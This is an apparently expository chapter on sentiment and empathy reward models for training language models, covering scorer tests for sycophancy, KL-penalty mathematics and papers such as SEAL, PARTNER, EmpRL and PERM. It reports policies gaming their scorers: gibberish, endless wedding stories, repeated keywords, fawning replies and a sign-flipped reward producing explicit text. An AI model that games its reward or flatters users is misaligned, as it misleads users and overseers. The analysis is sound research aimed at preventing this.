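*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) provides a method for testing a scorer on replies rewritten by a language model. It covers five features that can mislead a preference model: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For sycophancy, the language model follows one instruction to make a reply more agreeable by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language, without overdoing it, and another to remove such language. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing one with the original, because any habits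 of the rewriting model affect both.

For an empathy scorer, the padding can be stock phrases of comfort. A developer could take the candid reply to the man at the wedding and add phrases one at a time, such as "You are not alone", "I'm here for you" and "Your feelings are valid", recording the score after each. A small rise after the first might be fair, since the candid reply is a little brisk. If the score is still rising after the fifth, the scorer is rewarding the number of phrases. The EPITOME total already fails a mild form of this test, since it rose when the candid reply gained an unfounded reassurance.

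### Which features raise the score

Padding tests find only the flaws that the developer thought to look for. A wider search labels a large number of texts for many features and then estimates how much each feature adds to the score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this for an open-source reward model, using 160,800 pairs of conversations that Anthropic had published to train helpful and harmless assistants. In each pair, a person had chosen one conversation over the other. GPT-4 Turbo labelled every final reply for features such as helpfulness, honesty and eloquence, and as negative, neutral or positive in sentiment. Revel and colleagues then fitted the equation

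reward = α + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + … + error

with a separate α for each pair, which removes the effect of the prompt. Each β is the number of points that a feature adds when the other features stay the same.

A harmless reply scored 2.09 points higher than a harmful one, and a helpful reply scored 1.08 points higher than an unhelpful one. Each step up in sentiment added 0.77 points, so the two steps from negative to positive added 1.53, more than being helpful did. Honesty had a slightly negative coefficient (−0.17), though GPT-4 Turbo judged honesty only from the text. An earlier version of the reward model, trained only on web answers, summaries and artificial instructions, already added 0.59 points per step in sentiment, so the preference for positive text did not come only from Anthropic's data.

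In 26 per cent of the pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the reply that people had rejected. Many of these pairs were closely matched. GPT-4 Turbo gave both replies the same labels for helpfulness and harmlessness in 73 per cent of the whole collection.

Revel and colleagues also had a small language model reword 1 per cent of the pairs, and agreement with the human choices fell from 74 to 71 per cent. They told the model to change only vocabulary and grammar and to keep the meaning and intensity of every sentence, according to the prompt in the appendix to the preprint, *SEAL* (2024). The shifts in sentiment were therefore a side effect, although the researchers describe the result as a weakness for replies rewritten in a more positive tone. When the rewording made the chosen reply less positive or the rejected one more positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by about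 10 to 13 per cent.

That effect is modest, and it depends on GPT-4 Turbo's sentiment labels. Those labels had little or no correlation with the ones the same researchers got from two other models on a sample. The finding is still a useful warning, because a harmless change of wording should not alter which reply wins. A developer should repeat the labelling with a second model before relying on the exact coefficients for a new scorer.

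### Why good agreement does not make a scorer safe

Agreement is an average over ordinary replies, and training looks for extraordinary ones. The simplest form of optimisation shows the difference. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n replies to a message and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that 1 reply in 100 exploits a flaw in the scorer and always gets the top score. The chance that a set of 100 replies contains at least one exploit is

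1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

so the developer ends up with an exploit 63 per cent of the time. With 10 replies the figure is 10 per cent, and with 500 it is 99 per cent.

This flaw would barely change the result of the pair test. About 2 per cent of randomly drawn pairs would contain an exploit. A scorer that gets 78 per cent of ordinary pairs right and every pair with an exploit wrong has an overall accuracy of 0.98 × 0.78, or 76.4 per cent. That drop of 1.6 points is smaller than the standard error of a test with 300 pairs, which is about 2.4 points. In practice the drop would usually be even smaller, because test pairs mostly come from people or from models not trained against the scorer, which rarely produce exploits.

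Reinforcement learning can make a scorer's flaws more harmful than best-of-n sampling does. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy, so if 1 in 100 sampled replies exploits the scorer, that rate stays the same however many the developer samples. Reinforcement learning rewards the exploit, which makes it more likely next time, and after enough updates it may be the usual reply.

The pattern of a scorer's mistakes also matters. Two scorers could both agree with people on 78 per cent of pairs, with one making scattered mistakes and the other nearly always erring in favour of the more cheerful reply. The second is more dangerous, because a policy can learn to be more cheerful much more easily than it can learn a list of unrelated mistakes. The regression in *SEAL* can reveal that kind of pattern, which a single accuracy figure wouldn't show.

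High scores are especially suspect. The ratings used to train Shi and colleagues' evaluators never went above 1, but one evaluator, the rating predictor with ranking, gave a dialogue model's everyday replies an average of 1.23 before that model had any further training. No human rating can confirm that a reply scored 1.3 is better than one scored 1.1, yet a policy would receive a higher reward for the reply scored 1.3.

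A developer can adapt the pair test to check the high-scoring replies that training would favor. Before training, the developer draws 100 replies to each of a few hundred messages and asks people to compare the highest-scoring reply to each message with a random one from the same policy. If people often prefer the random reply, or if the top-scoring replies keep repeating the same phrase, the scorer needs more work. The raters should judge honesty and fairness to other people as well as empathy, since a test of warmth alone can miss a rise in endorsement. For the wedding message, they would need to notice if the top-scoring reply told the man he had done nothing wrong.

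## Rewarding the sentiment of the agent's own text

The simplest sentiment reward depends only on the text that the policy writes. Researchers have tried it mostly on stories and film reviews, which involve no user. This setting is artificial, but it is simple enough to work out the optimal policy exactly, and that policy's behavior explains most of the failures seen in practice.

### A classifier in place of a rater

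Ziegler and colleagues wanted to train language models on human judgements. To study their method in a controlled setting, they first used a known reward, the logit from a classifier they had trained on equal numbers of positive and negative Amazon reviews. The policy was GPT-2 after extra training on books. It continued book excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) for 24 more tokens.

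They also tested whether a reward model could learn the same standard from choices alone, using a simulated rater that always chose the continuation with the highest logit. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, training against the reward model raised the logit nearly as much as training against the classifier directly. Unlike real labellers, the simulated rater never makes careless choices. When two real labellers picked the most positive of four continuations, they agreed 38 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random picks.

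Even so, the policy trained on human choices beat the starting model on 88 per cent of excerpts and the classifier's policy on 77 per cent. The printed samples suggest why. In one excerpt, a woman looks up at a man and stands "as calmly as possible". The classifier's policy continues with "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it", which reads like a hotel review. The policy trained on human choices has the man smile at her and wait for her to smile back. The instructions told labellers to consider the moods of the characters and narrator and the mood of the events, which a product rating doesn't record.

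The policy trained on human choices developed its own habit of describing smiles, which appear in seven of its nine sample continuations, compared with two of the nine from the classifier's policy and none from the starting model. The 77 per cent figure also somewhat overstates the advantage of human feedback, because the judges came from the same pool of labellers whose choices had trained the winning policy. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous", with reason. In the same project they trained models to summarise, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the labellers preferred sentences copied wholesale from the original, although the researchers had only asked them to ensure accuracy.

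### A price on distance from the starting model

All of these policies were trained with a KL penalty. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it, the policy produced the same continuation for every excerpt they printed: "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average logit was about 8, which means the classifier gave this text a 99.97 per cent probability of being positive. The classifier had been trained on real reviews, so it had not learned to give gibberish a low score. They also tried adding a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied, but that only produced different gibberish ("Love this ride instantly tightly").

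Padula and Soemers also dropped the penalty when they trained models to write positive film reviews. The reward rose faster and ended higher. They point out that the quality of the language may also have fallen, which the reward could not have reflected.

The penalty replaces the scorer's number r(y) for a text y with

R(y) = r(y) − β log [π(y) / ρ(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to the text, ρ(y) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the price of moving away. If training has made a text 100 times as likely as it was, the policy pays 4.6β for writing it. The average of the log ratio over the texts that the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π, ρ), and its unit is the nat.

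For the runs on human judgements of sentiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a KL of 10 nats. They adjusted β at each step, raising it by up to 2 per cent when the KL was above the target and lowering it by up to 2 per cent when the KL was below. Over 24 tokens, 10 nats averages 0.42 per token, so a typical token was about 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model. Over the whole continuation, these factors multiply to about 22,000.

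In tests with a smaller GPT-2 and the Amazon classifier, the reward kept rising as the researchers allowed a larger KL, but the samples became less natural. Researchers therefore have to choose β by judgement rather than by maximizing the reward.

### The best policy at a given price

For a single prompt, training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, ρ)

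The sum runs over every text the policy could write. The best policy turns out to be

π*(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β)

In words, take each text's original probability, multiply it by the exponential of its reward divided by β, and divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why nothing can beat this, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / ρ(y)] + β log Z

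Putting this into J makes ρ cancel and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J is therefore largest when π equals π*.

The formula gives the optimum that a policy approaches as training continues. After training on two million continuations, Ziegler and colleagues still found a significant gap between the reward their policies earned and the best possible reward at the same KL, though longer training closed most of it.

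### Three ways to continue a story

Suppose a story opens with Anna getting off a train and looking for her friend, and that only three continuations exist. In the neutral one the friend is late and Anna waits under the clock. In the hopeful one he waves from the far end of the platform. In the third he takes her straight to a wedding party, where everyone dances until dawn. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001, and a sentiment scorer gives them rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. (All of these numbers are invented.)

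With β at 0.5, the three products are

- neutral: 0.70 × e^0.4 = 1.044
- hopeful: 0.299 × e^1.2 = 0.993
- wedding: 0.001 × e^2 = 0.007

They add up to 2.044, so the wedding has 0.4 per cent of the probability. With β at 0.05, the exponents are ten times as large, and e^20 is about 485 million.

| | Neutral | Hopeful | Wedding | Average reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.32 | 0 |
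| β = 0.5 | 51% | 49% | 0.4% | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| β = 0.1 | 3.5% | 82% | 15% | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.01% | 9% | 91% | 0.96 | 6.1 |

A β between 0.1 and 0.5 would probably best suit a developer who wanted slightly more cheerful stories. Below about 0.07, the wedding becomes the most likely continuation, even though its score is only 0.4 higher than the hopeful one's. The developer couldn't detect this change from the average reward, which keeps rising as β falls.

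The starting model rarely writes about the wedding, but that does little to keep training from reinforcing it. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 1,024 continuations, so a text with a probability of 0.001 appears about once per batch. The model would produce the wedding almost immediately, and training would make it a little more likely each time.

### Weddings at the end of every story

A result similar to the one in the last row of the table reportedly occurred at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2019 study, told another researcher that a team there had accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever opening the model received, its story ended at a wedding party. The plot usually got there by reasonable steps, but at least once the model ended its story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

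The published account is a researcher's rough paraphrase of what Christiano said, and it gives neither the reward values nor the strength of the penalty. The team had also tried only openings taken from fiction. Still, the formula predicts this behaviour for a small β, so there is no particular reason to doubt the account.

A comment on the published account attributes the choice of weddings to the reward model, which was a weak predictor of sentiment and was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding therefore scored highest however the story began, even though a reader might find a recovery from illness or a reunion just as happy. A small difference in score can decide nearly every ending. If a wedding scores only 0.2 higher than a reunion, then at a β of 0.05 that lead multiplies the odds of a wedding over a reunion by e^4, or about 55.

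The scorer rates each story separately, so it doesn't penalize repetition either, and the thousandth wedding scores as high as the first. A dialogue agent can overuse a comforting phrase in the same way. Each user may find the phrase pleasant, and the developer will notice the repetition only by looking at many conversations together.

The wedding stories were readable, unlike the text that GPT-2 produced with no penalty. Presumably a weak penalty, or an early end to training, had kept the model close enough to its starting point to write fluent prose but not varied stories. The lack of variety is harder to spot than unreadable text, because a single story with a wedding in it looks fine.

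### Fluent text with the sign reversed

Because the KL penalty only measures distance from the starting model, it keeps text fluent whether the text is good or bad. Ziegler and colleagues discovered this by accident in one of their runs on human ratings, when a change to their code reversed the sign of the reward. They write that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. They don't explain the interaction further, but most likely the first reversal turned the penalty into a bonus for moving away from natural language, and the second turned it back into a penalty.

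Training now pushed the model toward the most negative text it could write in good English. In the formula, each text's original probability was multiplied by e^(−r/β). The labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so these earned the highest reward once the sign was reversed. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent.

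The researchers were asleep while this happened and found out only when training had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which assembly-line workers can pull to stop production, would have let any labeller halt the run. A reversed Amazon classifier would probably have done less damage and produced a stream of complaints. In an agent that talks to people in distress, the same bug could produce fluent, cruel replies, which is reason enough for someone to read a few dozen replies early in every run.

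### Film reviews as a test bed

Sentiment later became a standard task for comparing training methods, because a classifier can serve as the true reward by definition. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used it to test a method known as DPO, which trains a policy on pairs of texts without building a separate reward model. They start from the equation that expresses the reward in terms of the best policy and put it into the Bradley–Terry model of preference. The term β log Z is the same for both texts in a pair, so it cancels:

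P(a preferred to b) = σ(β log [π(a) / ρ(a)] − β log [π(b) / ρ(b)])

Training then adjusts the policy directly, so that the choices in the data become as probable as possible under this equation.

In the sentiment test, a version of GPT-2 already trained on film reviews continued the openings of other reviews, and a classifier picked the more positive of two continuations. Rafailov and colleagues did 22 training runs with several methods and settings, measuring the average reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL. It even outperformed PPO with direct access to the classifier's score, although both methods optimize the same objective.

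This is good evidence that DPO is an efficient optimiser, but not that the reviews were worth reading, because the classifier's score was the only measure of their quality. The human raters in the study compared summaries instead. Film reviews are also an unusually easy test for a review classifier, because a review is supposed to make clear whether its writer liked the film. If a developer used the same classifier to make training pairs for a support agent, DPO would efficiently train the agent to write whatever the classifier scores highly.

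### Probability, logit or capped sum

Only the ratio r/β appears in the formula for the best policy, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β of 0.1 therefore means nothing until one knows the scale of the score. Choosing that scale matters more in a dialogue than in a story. If the scorer's only input is the reply, the formula becomes

π*(reply | message) ∝ ρ(reply | message) × e^(r(reply)/β)

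and the user's message affects nothing except the starting model's probabilities. The pull towards cheerful replies is equally strong for every user, and the KL penalty alone keeps the reply relevant. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it in the same way, for what they call "coherence and topicality".

Take the woman whose mother died on Tuesday. Suppose the starting model is 300,000 times as likely to answer "I'm so sorry" as "That's wonderful news!" Suppose also that a review classifier gives the first reply a logit of −2 and the second a logit of 6, which correspond to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.998. With β at 0.5, the two forms of reward lead to very different policies:

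- **Logit.** The gap is 8, and e^(8/0.5) is about 8.9 million. The best policy is 30 times as likely to congratulate her as to say sorry.
- **Probability.** The gap is 0.88, and e^(0.88/0.5) is about 5.8. The best policy is still some 52,000 times as likely to say sorry.

A reward between 0 and 1, such as the classifier's probability, can change the odds between two replies by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is 7.4 when β is 0.5. A logit reward has no such limit. But the probability is only safer at a given β. If the developer lowered β below about 0.07, the congratulations would win under the probability reward too.

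The probability also flattens out near 0, as it does near 1, so a policy that starts with very negative text gets little signal about how to improve. This flatness may help a support agent, because honest replies about painful events tend to score near 0, where the probability differs little between the more candid replies and the rest. GRPO partly removes this benefit because it divides by the standard deviation, which makes the advantages as large for four replies with probabilities between 0.997 and 0.999 as for four between 0.1 and 0.9.

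Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward is a compromise. The reward can't rise above 0, so making a plainly positive reply more cheerful adds almost nothing, but a very negative reply can still lower the reward a great deal. With β at 1, the formula multiplies each text's original probability by the classifier's probability that the text is positive. If the classifier is right, then by Bayes' rule this gives the distribution of the starting model's own texts given that they are positive.

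Summing values from a word list creates a cruder version of the scale problem, because the sum grows with every word. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) trained models to continue film reviews and needed a reward simple enough to compare with what the models had learned internally. They added up the VADER values of all the words in the review and divided by 5, so each "great" added 0.62 to the reward. With their KL coefficient of 0.5, one more "great" multiplies a text's weight in the formula by about 3.5, and the tenth "great" has the same effect as the first. They used the word values without VADER's rule for negation, so "not great" received the same reward as "great".

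PPO training collapsed when Marks and colleagues left this reward unbounded, so they clipped it to between −10 and 10. Reaching the upper limit takes 17 uses of "great", and few natural reviews would come near it. The clipping therefore protects the optimiser from extreme rewards but barely restrains the text. Padula and Soemers used the complete VADER score, which is tighter because it always lies between −1 and 1 and each further positive word adds less. Two of their three models, GPT-2 and one with 410 million parameters, improved steadily with it. The third, which was much larger, failed to improve with either VADER or a trained classifier, and Padula and Soemers attributed this to a software incompatibility.

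A lower cap can change which texts the policy favours, as well as keep training stable. In the story about Anna, suppose the developer caps the reward at 0.6, the level of the hopeful continuation. The wedding then also earns 0.6. Even with β at 0.05, its share drops from 91 per cent to 0.3 per cent, and the hopeful continuation gets nearly all the rest. Texts that reach the cap all earn the same reward, so the best policy chooses among them in the same proportions as the starting model did.

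The cap is hard to set. For the grieving woman, it would have to be at a logit of −2 or lower for "That's wonderful news!" to earn no more than "I'm so sorry". A reward capped that low would do little except discourage hostile replies, and that may be the most a developer should expect from a score that ignores the user's message.

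## Rewarding the empathy of a reply

A scorer that takes in the user's message along with the reply should prevent the worst outcome for the grieving woman, because it can score "That's wonderful news!" low after a death and high after a birth. The reward in the formula for the best policy becomes r(message, reply), so training can favour a different reply for each person. But this works only to the extent that the score depends on the message. If one stock reply gets nearly full marks after every message, a policy trained with a small β will send it to everybody.

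The EPITOME classifier comes close to allowing this. A follow-up paper, *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2021), used it to compare several programs that rewrite volunteers' replies to make them more empathic. One program, built to change the style of a text, used about one distinct word for every 10,000 words it wrote. Its answer to two of the three messages printed in the paper is "I'm sorry to hear that." It still raised the classifier's total score, out of 6, by 0.97 points on average. DialoGPT, a dialogue model trained on Reddit, gave far more varied replies but raised the score by about half as much.

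### Training on deleted sentences

Sharma and colleagues designed a program, PARTNER, to keep such replies from earning the highest reward. It edits what a volunteer on TalkLife has already written. In their example, someone posts "I can't deal with this part of my bipolar. I need help." and a volunteer answers "Don't worry! Try to relax. Anyone you can talk to?" A better version replaces "Don't worry!" with "Being Manic is no fun. It's scary!" and an apology, and keeps the rest. They chose editing over writing from scratch so that a person who knows the situation stays involved.

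The policy starts from DialoGPT. It takes as input the seeker's post and two sentences of the reply at a time. It can insert a sentence before, between or after those two, replace one of them, or stop. Unless it stops, it also writes the new sentence.

Teaching a model by example to make replies more empathic would take many pairs of replies, before and after an expert improved them, and no such collection existed. Sharma and colleagues did have 3.33 million exchanges about mental health, with empathy scores from the classifier, so they built the pairs in reverse. They found replies containing a highly empathic sentence, deleted that sentence, and trained the model to put it back. This warm start needs no expert rewriting, and the model learns from sentences that real volunteers sent to the people they were helping. Its weakness is that every "before" version is a good reply with a sentence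 removed. Replies that were dismissive from the start probably look different, and the warm start gave the model no practice on them.

After the warm start, they trained the policy with REINFORCE, using the loss

loss = −(r − b) × [log p(place) + log p(sentence)]

where r is the reward for the edit and b is the average of the previous 100 rewards. An edit that beats the recent average becomes more likely. The place and the sentence share the credit, so a good sentence in a bad spot and a bad sentence in a good spot can get the same update. Training ran for 20,000 steps of 16 edits each.

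### Four terms in one reward

The reward adds up four scores:

r = 1.0 × empathy + 10 × fluency + 0.1 × coherence + 0.1 × mutual information

Each term after the first is meant to block a way for a bad reply to earn empathy points. The fluency term uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts each word of a text, on average.

| Term | How it is computed | Flaw it answers | What it cannot detect |
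|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | EPITOME total of the edited reply minus that of the original | Cold replies, and edits that remove warmth | Whether the comfort is true or deserved |
| Fluency | 1 divided by the perplexity under GPT-2 | Garbled text such as "Scary it is manic being" | Clichés, which are highly predictable and so score well |
| Coherence | Average probability that the new sentence belongs with those around it | Congratulations on a promotion in a reply about a lost job | A sentence that repeats its neighbours in other words |
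| Mutual information | ½ log p(reply given post) + ½ log p(post given reply) | Stock phrases that suit any post | Specific statements that are false |

The mutual information term needs a second language model, trained to predict the post from the reply. A reply like "I understand how you feel" reveals almost nothing about the post, so the model gives the post a low probability and the reward falls. "You did nothing wrong at your sister's wedding" reveals much more and earns a higher reward. The term therefore discourages empty comfort, but it may also encourage replies that endorse what the poster did in detail.

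The weights determine how much protection each term gives. Sharma and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 for each term and kept the best combination. At a weight of 0.1, coherence can add at most 0.1 to the reward, while one more level of empathy adds 1. A sentence that raises the empathy total by one level therefore increases the reward even if it makes no sense in context, unless the other terms fall enough to offset the gain. Fluency protects more strongly. A reply with a perplexity of 7.4, about the average for PARTNER's replies, earns 1.35 from the fluency term, and its perplexity would have to rise to about 28 to cancel the gain from one level of empathy.

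### Ablations and expert judges

To find out what each part contributed, Sharma and colleagues retrained the program with parts missing.

| Version | Gain in empathy | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 0.75 | 7.19 | 42.4 |
| Full reward | 1.64 | 7.36 | 38.1 |
| Without coherence | 1.61 | 7.28 | 38.4 |
| Without mutual information | 1.61 | 7.33 | 38.6 |

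Reinforcement learning more than doubled the gain in empathy, but the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the gain, so the result mainly shows that the optimiser worked. Variety fell by about a tenth, though longer replies could explain some of the drop because they lower this measure. By these measures, the two small terms had very little effect. The mutual information term was meant to protect variety, but the version without it was slightly more varied.

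The human evaluation is better evidence. Six graduate students in clinical psychology compared pairs of replies to the same post, with 50 to 100 examples per comparison. They found PARTNER's replies more empathic and more specific than those of every rival program, though DialoGPT's were more fluent. They judged PARTNER's replies more empathic than those of versions of PARTNER without the coherence or mutual information rewards about 55 per cent of the time. Sharma and colleagues call this statistically significant, but with so few examples, a margin of that size would ordinarily be within the range of chance.

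The students also compared PARTNER's rewrites with those of people trained in therapy, and preferred the human version 80 to 90 per cent of the time. They preferred PARTNER's version mostly where the expert had left the volunteer's reply unchanged. Those experts may have missed something. They may also have thought the reply was fine, and judges asked which of two texts is more empathic may usually pick the one that expresses more empathy.

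The reward is less useful for newer models. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Qwen2.5-7B, a far more capable model, and tested the result on EQ-Bench3, where a language model grades emotional intelligence in difficult social situations. The overall score fell from 60.1 to 59.7 out of 100. Warmth rose from 10.4 to 11.2 out of 20, but the marks for insight and emotional reasoning barely changed. Newer models already offer sympathy, which a small model in 2021 had to learn, so a reward for the presence of sympathy can teach them little besides tone.

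### Repeated keywords in a self-attachment guide

*A Multilingual Virtual Guide for Self-Attachment Technique* (Law, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot for self-attachment, a self-help therapy in which people imagine caring for their childhood selves. The chatbot follows a fixed script to recommend exercises and ask how they went. To make the Mandarin script more varied and empathic, Law and colleagues trained a Chinese GPT-2 with PPO to rewrite its lines.

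Their reward also had terms for empathy, staying on topic and fluency. The empathy term was a classifier's logit for the label "highly empathic". The classifier was trained on 1,100 rated lines and apparently scored each line without the user's message. The topic term was also a logit, from a model that identified which line of the script a rewrite came from. The fluency term was the inverse of perplexity, minus a penalty for every repeated word other than common ones like "the".

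When Law and colleagues tried removing the repetition penalty, the policy began repeating keywords and empathic terms. They report this in a single sentence, without figures, but it can easily be explained by the reward's design. As with the logit rewards above, a second and third "understand" may keep raising the score. The inverse-perplexity part of the fluency term does little to discourage this, because it can never exceed 1 and language models tend to assign high probability to repeated text.

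The penalty fixes the problem within a single line, but it doesn't catch a line that makes the same point twice in different words, or many lines that open with the same apology. Law and colleagues handled these cases by generating every line in advance and inspecting it by hand before any user could receive it. This is possible for a script but not for open conversation.

Law and colleagues then tested the chatbot for five days with 42 volunteers, who were not patients. Of those who used the lines trained by reinforcement learning, 85 per cent agreed that the chatbot seemed highly empathic. For a simpler version, trained mainly to imitate rewrites with high empathy ratings, the figure was 86 per cent. More people found the reinforcement-learning lines natural (96 against 77 per cent), but fewer found them engaging (85 against 93 per cent). The groups were small, with as few as 13 people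 in one trial, so only the gap in naturalness looks meaningful. They also found PPO hard to control, because results varied widely between runs and whenever they changed the weights. Imitation seems more sensible for a fixed script.

### Matching a reference

All these systems push the empathy score as high as the other reward terms allow. *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead introduces EmpRL, a method that trains the policy to match the empathy of human replies. It uses a dataset of conversations in which each message has a human-written reply, and the reward is highest when the policy's reply shows the same levels of empathy as the human one.

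Three classifiers, trained on EPITOME's Reddit data, assign the human reply a level for each of the three mechanisms. They then give the probability that the policy's reply has each of those same levels. The reward is

reward = exp(−L), where L = −log p₁ − log p₂ − log p₃

which is just the product of the three probabilities. If the classifiers give the right levels probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the reward is 0.36. It can never exceed 1.

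Suppose someone recalls a childhood trip to an amusement park, and the human listener answers, "What sweet memories to hold on to." A policy rewarded for the highest EPITOME total would gain by adding a question and a statement of its own feelings. Under EmpRL, each addition would reduce the reward by moving the reply away from the human listener's empathy levels. This discourages piling up comfort and lets the right amount of empathy vary from message to message.

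The reward depends only on the levels of the three measures. Suppose the human reply to the man at the wedding was the candid one, with a strong interpretation and nothing on the other two measures. The endorsing reply also contains a strong interpretation, "That must be so painful", so it could earn the same reward. EmpRL also needs a human reply for every training message, and the policy picks up the habits of the people who wrote those replies. If listeners in the collection rarely asked questions, the policy will learn not to ask them.

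Ma and colleagues trained T5, a model with 220 million parameters, on EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of nearly 25,000 conversations about emotional experiences. Reinforcement learning raised the agreement with human empathy levels from 65.7 to 69.4 per cent, again according to the classifiers behind the reward. Variety, measured by distinct word pairs, also rose from 25.2 to 29.0, whereas it had fallen with PARTNER. The target changes with each message, which may explain the difference. Without the KL penalty, perplexity kept rising, and Ma and colleagues had to stop that run at 600 steps instead of 1,600 to get a usable comparison.

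In a blind test on 100 conversations, three graduate students from the research team preferred EmpRL to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 by 42 per cent to 35, with the rest tied. They preferred ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) to EmpRL by 44 per cent to 10. The test did not include T5 without reinforcement learning, so there is no human evaluation of how much the reward improved the replies.

### Three judgements and a harmonic mean

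The reward that Wang and colleagues proposed in *PERM* replaces classifiers with a language model, GPT-4o-mini, that grades according to written rubrics. It follows a psychological theory from 1981, the empathy cycle, in which a helper first takes in what someone feels, then expresses that understanding, and the other person then perceives it. The policy has to write a short analysis of the user's situation before its reply. The judging model gives three scores from 1 to 5, which are then rescaled to between 0 and 1:

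- Resonation, scored on the analysis, is how well it identifies what the user feels and why.
- Expression is how natural and well judged the wording is. Formulas like "I can understand why..." get a 2.
- Reception is how the user would probably feel on reading the reply. The judging model has to imagine being the user, and gives a 1 to replies that ignore the user or feel like an intrusive psychoanalysis.

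Wang and colleagues combine these with a harmonic mean, which is 3 divided by the sum of 1/score. Take a warm, polished reply based on a misreading of the user, with 0.9 for expression, 0.9 for reception and 0.1 for resonation. The ordinary average is 0.63, a respectable reward. The harmonic mean is

3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 3 / 12.2 = 0.25

The harmonic mean also changes how much the policy gains from each improvement. Raising the score of 0.1 to 0.2 increases it by 0.17, while raising one of the 0.9 scores to 1.0 increases it by only 0.002. With an ordinary average, either improvement would add 0.03, so the policy would make whichever was easier, most likely the one in wording.

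This prevents one good score from making up for a bad one. It doesn't help when all three scores are wrong in the same direction, which is a real risk because the same model produces them. For example, if the analysis of the man at the wedding wrongly listed reassurance as what he needs, a kind, well-written endorsement would score well on expression and reception too.

A fourth score is meant to catch some of this. Wang and colleagues call it the bystander's view. It grades the reply out of 100 on usefulness, clarity, brevity, objectivity and accuracy, and its rubric states that emotional expressiveness alone must not raise the mark. The full reward is

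reward = harmonic mean − 0.5 × (1 − bystander score)

with the bystander score rescaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose the candid reply gets 4 out of 5 on all three empathy scores, and the endorsing reply gets 4, 4 and 5. If the rescaling divides by 5, the harmonic means are 0.80 and 0.86. The endorsing reply still wins unless "You did nothing wrong" costs it more than 11 points out of 100 for quality. Objectivity and accuracy carry 40 points between them, so a careful judging model could easily take off that many when the man admits that he shouted. If he left that out, it would have no grounds to.

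The reward also drops by 0.001 for each token over 768. This stops replies from growing without limit, but 768 tokens is several hundred words, so a reply to a one-line message can still contain a lot of padding.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 messages with GRPO, and its EQ-Bench3 score rose from 60.1 to 66.6. A general-purpose reward model brought it to 62.3. They then removed one part at a time:

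| Part removed | Overall (out of 100) | Warmth (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 12.7 |
| Resonation | 62.3 | 11.8 |
| Expression | 66.2 | 12.1 |
| Reception | 65.6 | 11.7 |
| Bystander | 64.9 | 13.1 |

The last row is the most useful for designing a reward. Without the quality penalty, the replies became warmer but worse, and Wang and colleagues describe them as fawning. The penalty's exact weight mattered less, since weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 gave overall scores between 66.2 and 66.6. Resonation contributed by far the most, which supports grading the policy's understanding separately from its tone. Expression contributed almost nothing overall, possibly because the prompt printed for it in the appendix gives the judging model the analysis instead of the reply, though that may be a misprint.

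Language models graded both the training and this test, so shared biases could account for part of the improvement. A study with 68 participants only partly supports the improvement. In 72 per cent of comparisons on EQ-Bench3 scenarios, participants thought the PERM model handled the situation better than the model trained with the general reward. For empathy in everyday conversations, the two models tied at 50 per cent.

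One of the printed examples also shows a risk in rewarding deep understanding. Emily, a mother at home, writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful and quiet. The PERM model replies that such moments can feel "a little bittersweet" and that she deserves this peace. Wang and colleagues count this as a success because their scenario calls the quiet moment "rare", which they take as a sign that she is tired. A judging model that is given the scenario can check the guess. But a real user who wrote the same message may simply be enjoying the quiet, and a policy trained to look for hidden distress would suggest to her that she is distressed.

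### Rewards that change with the person

A fixed rubric also assumes that people want roughly the same thing. *Echo-N1*, a paper on a companion chatbot, notes that the same reply may seem pushy to a reserved person and friendly to a more expressive one. Self-reported preferences aren't a reliable guide, because someone who says they like enthusiasm may want calm, practical help in a bad week. The paper's scorer therefore uses the recent conversation to infer what the user wants.

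To build the training data, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a profile of the user and five replies, graded from 1 to 5 for that user. The conversation's original annotator then checked the results, which brings the labels somewhat closer to the recipient's view than a stranger's ratings would be.

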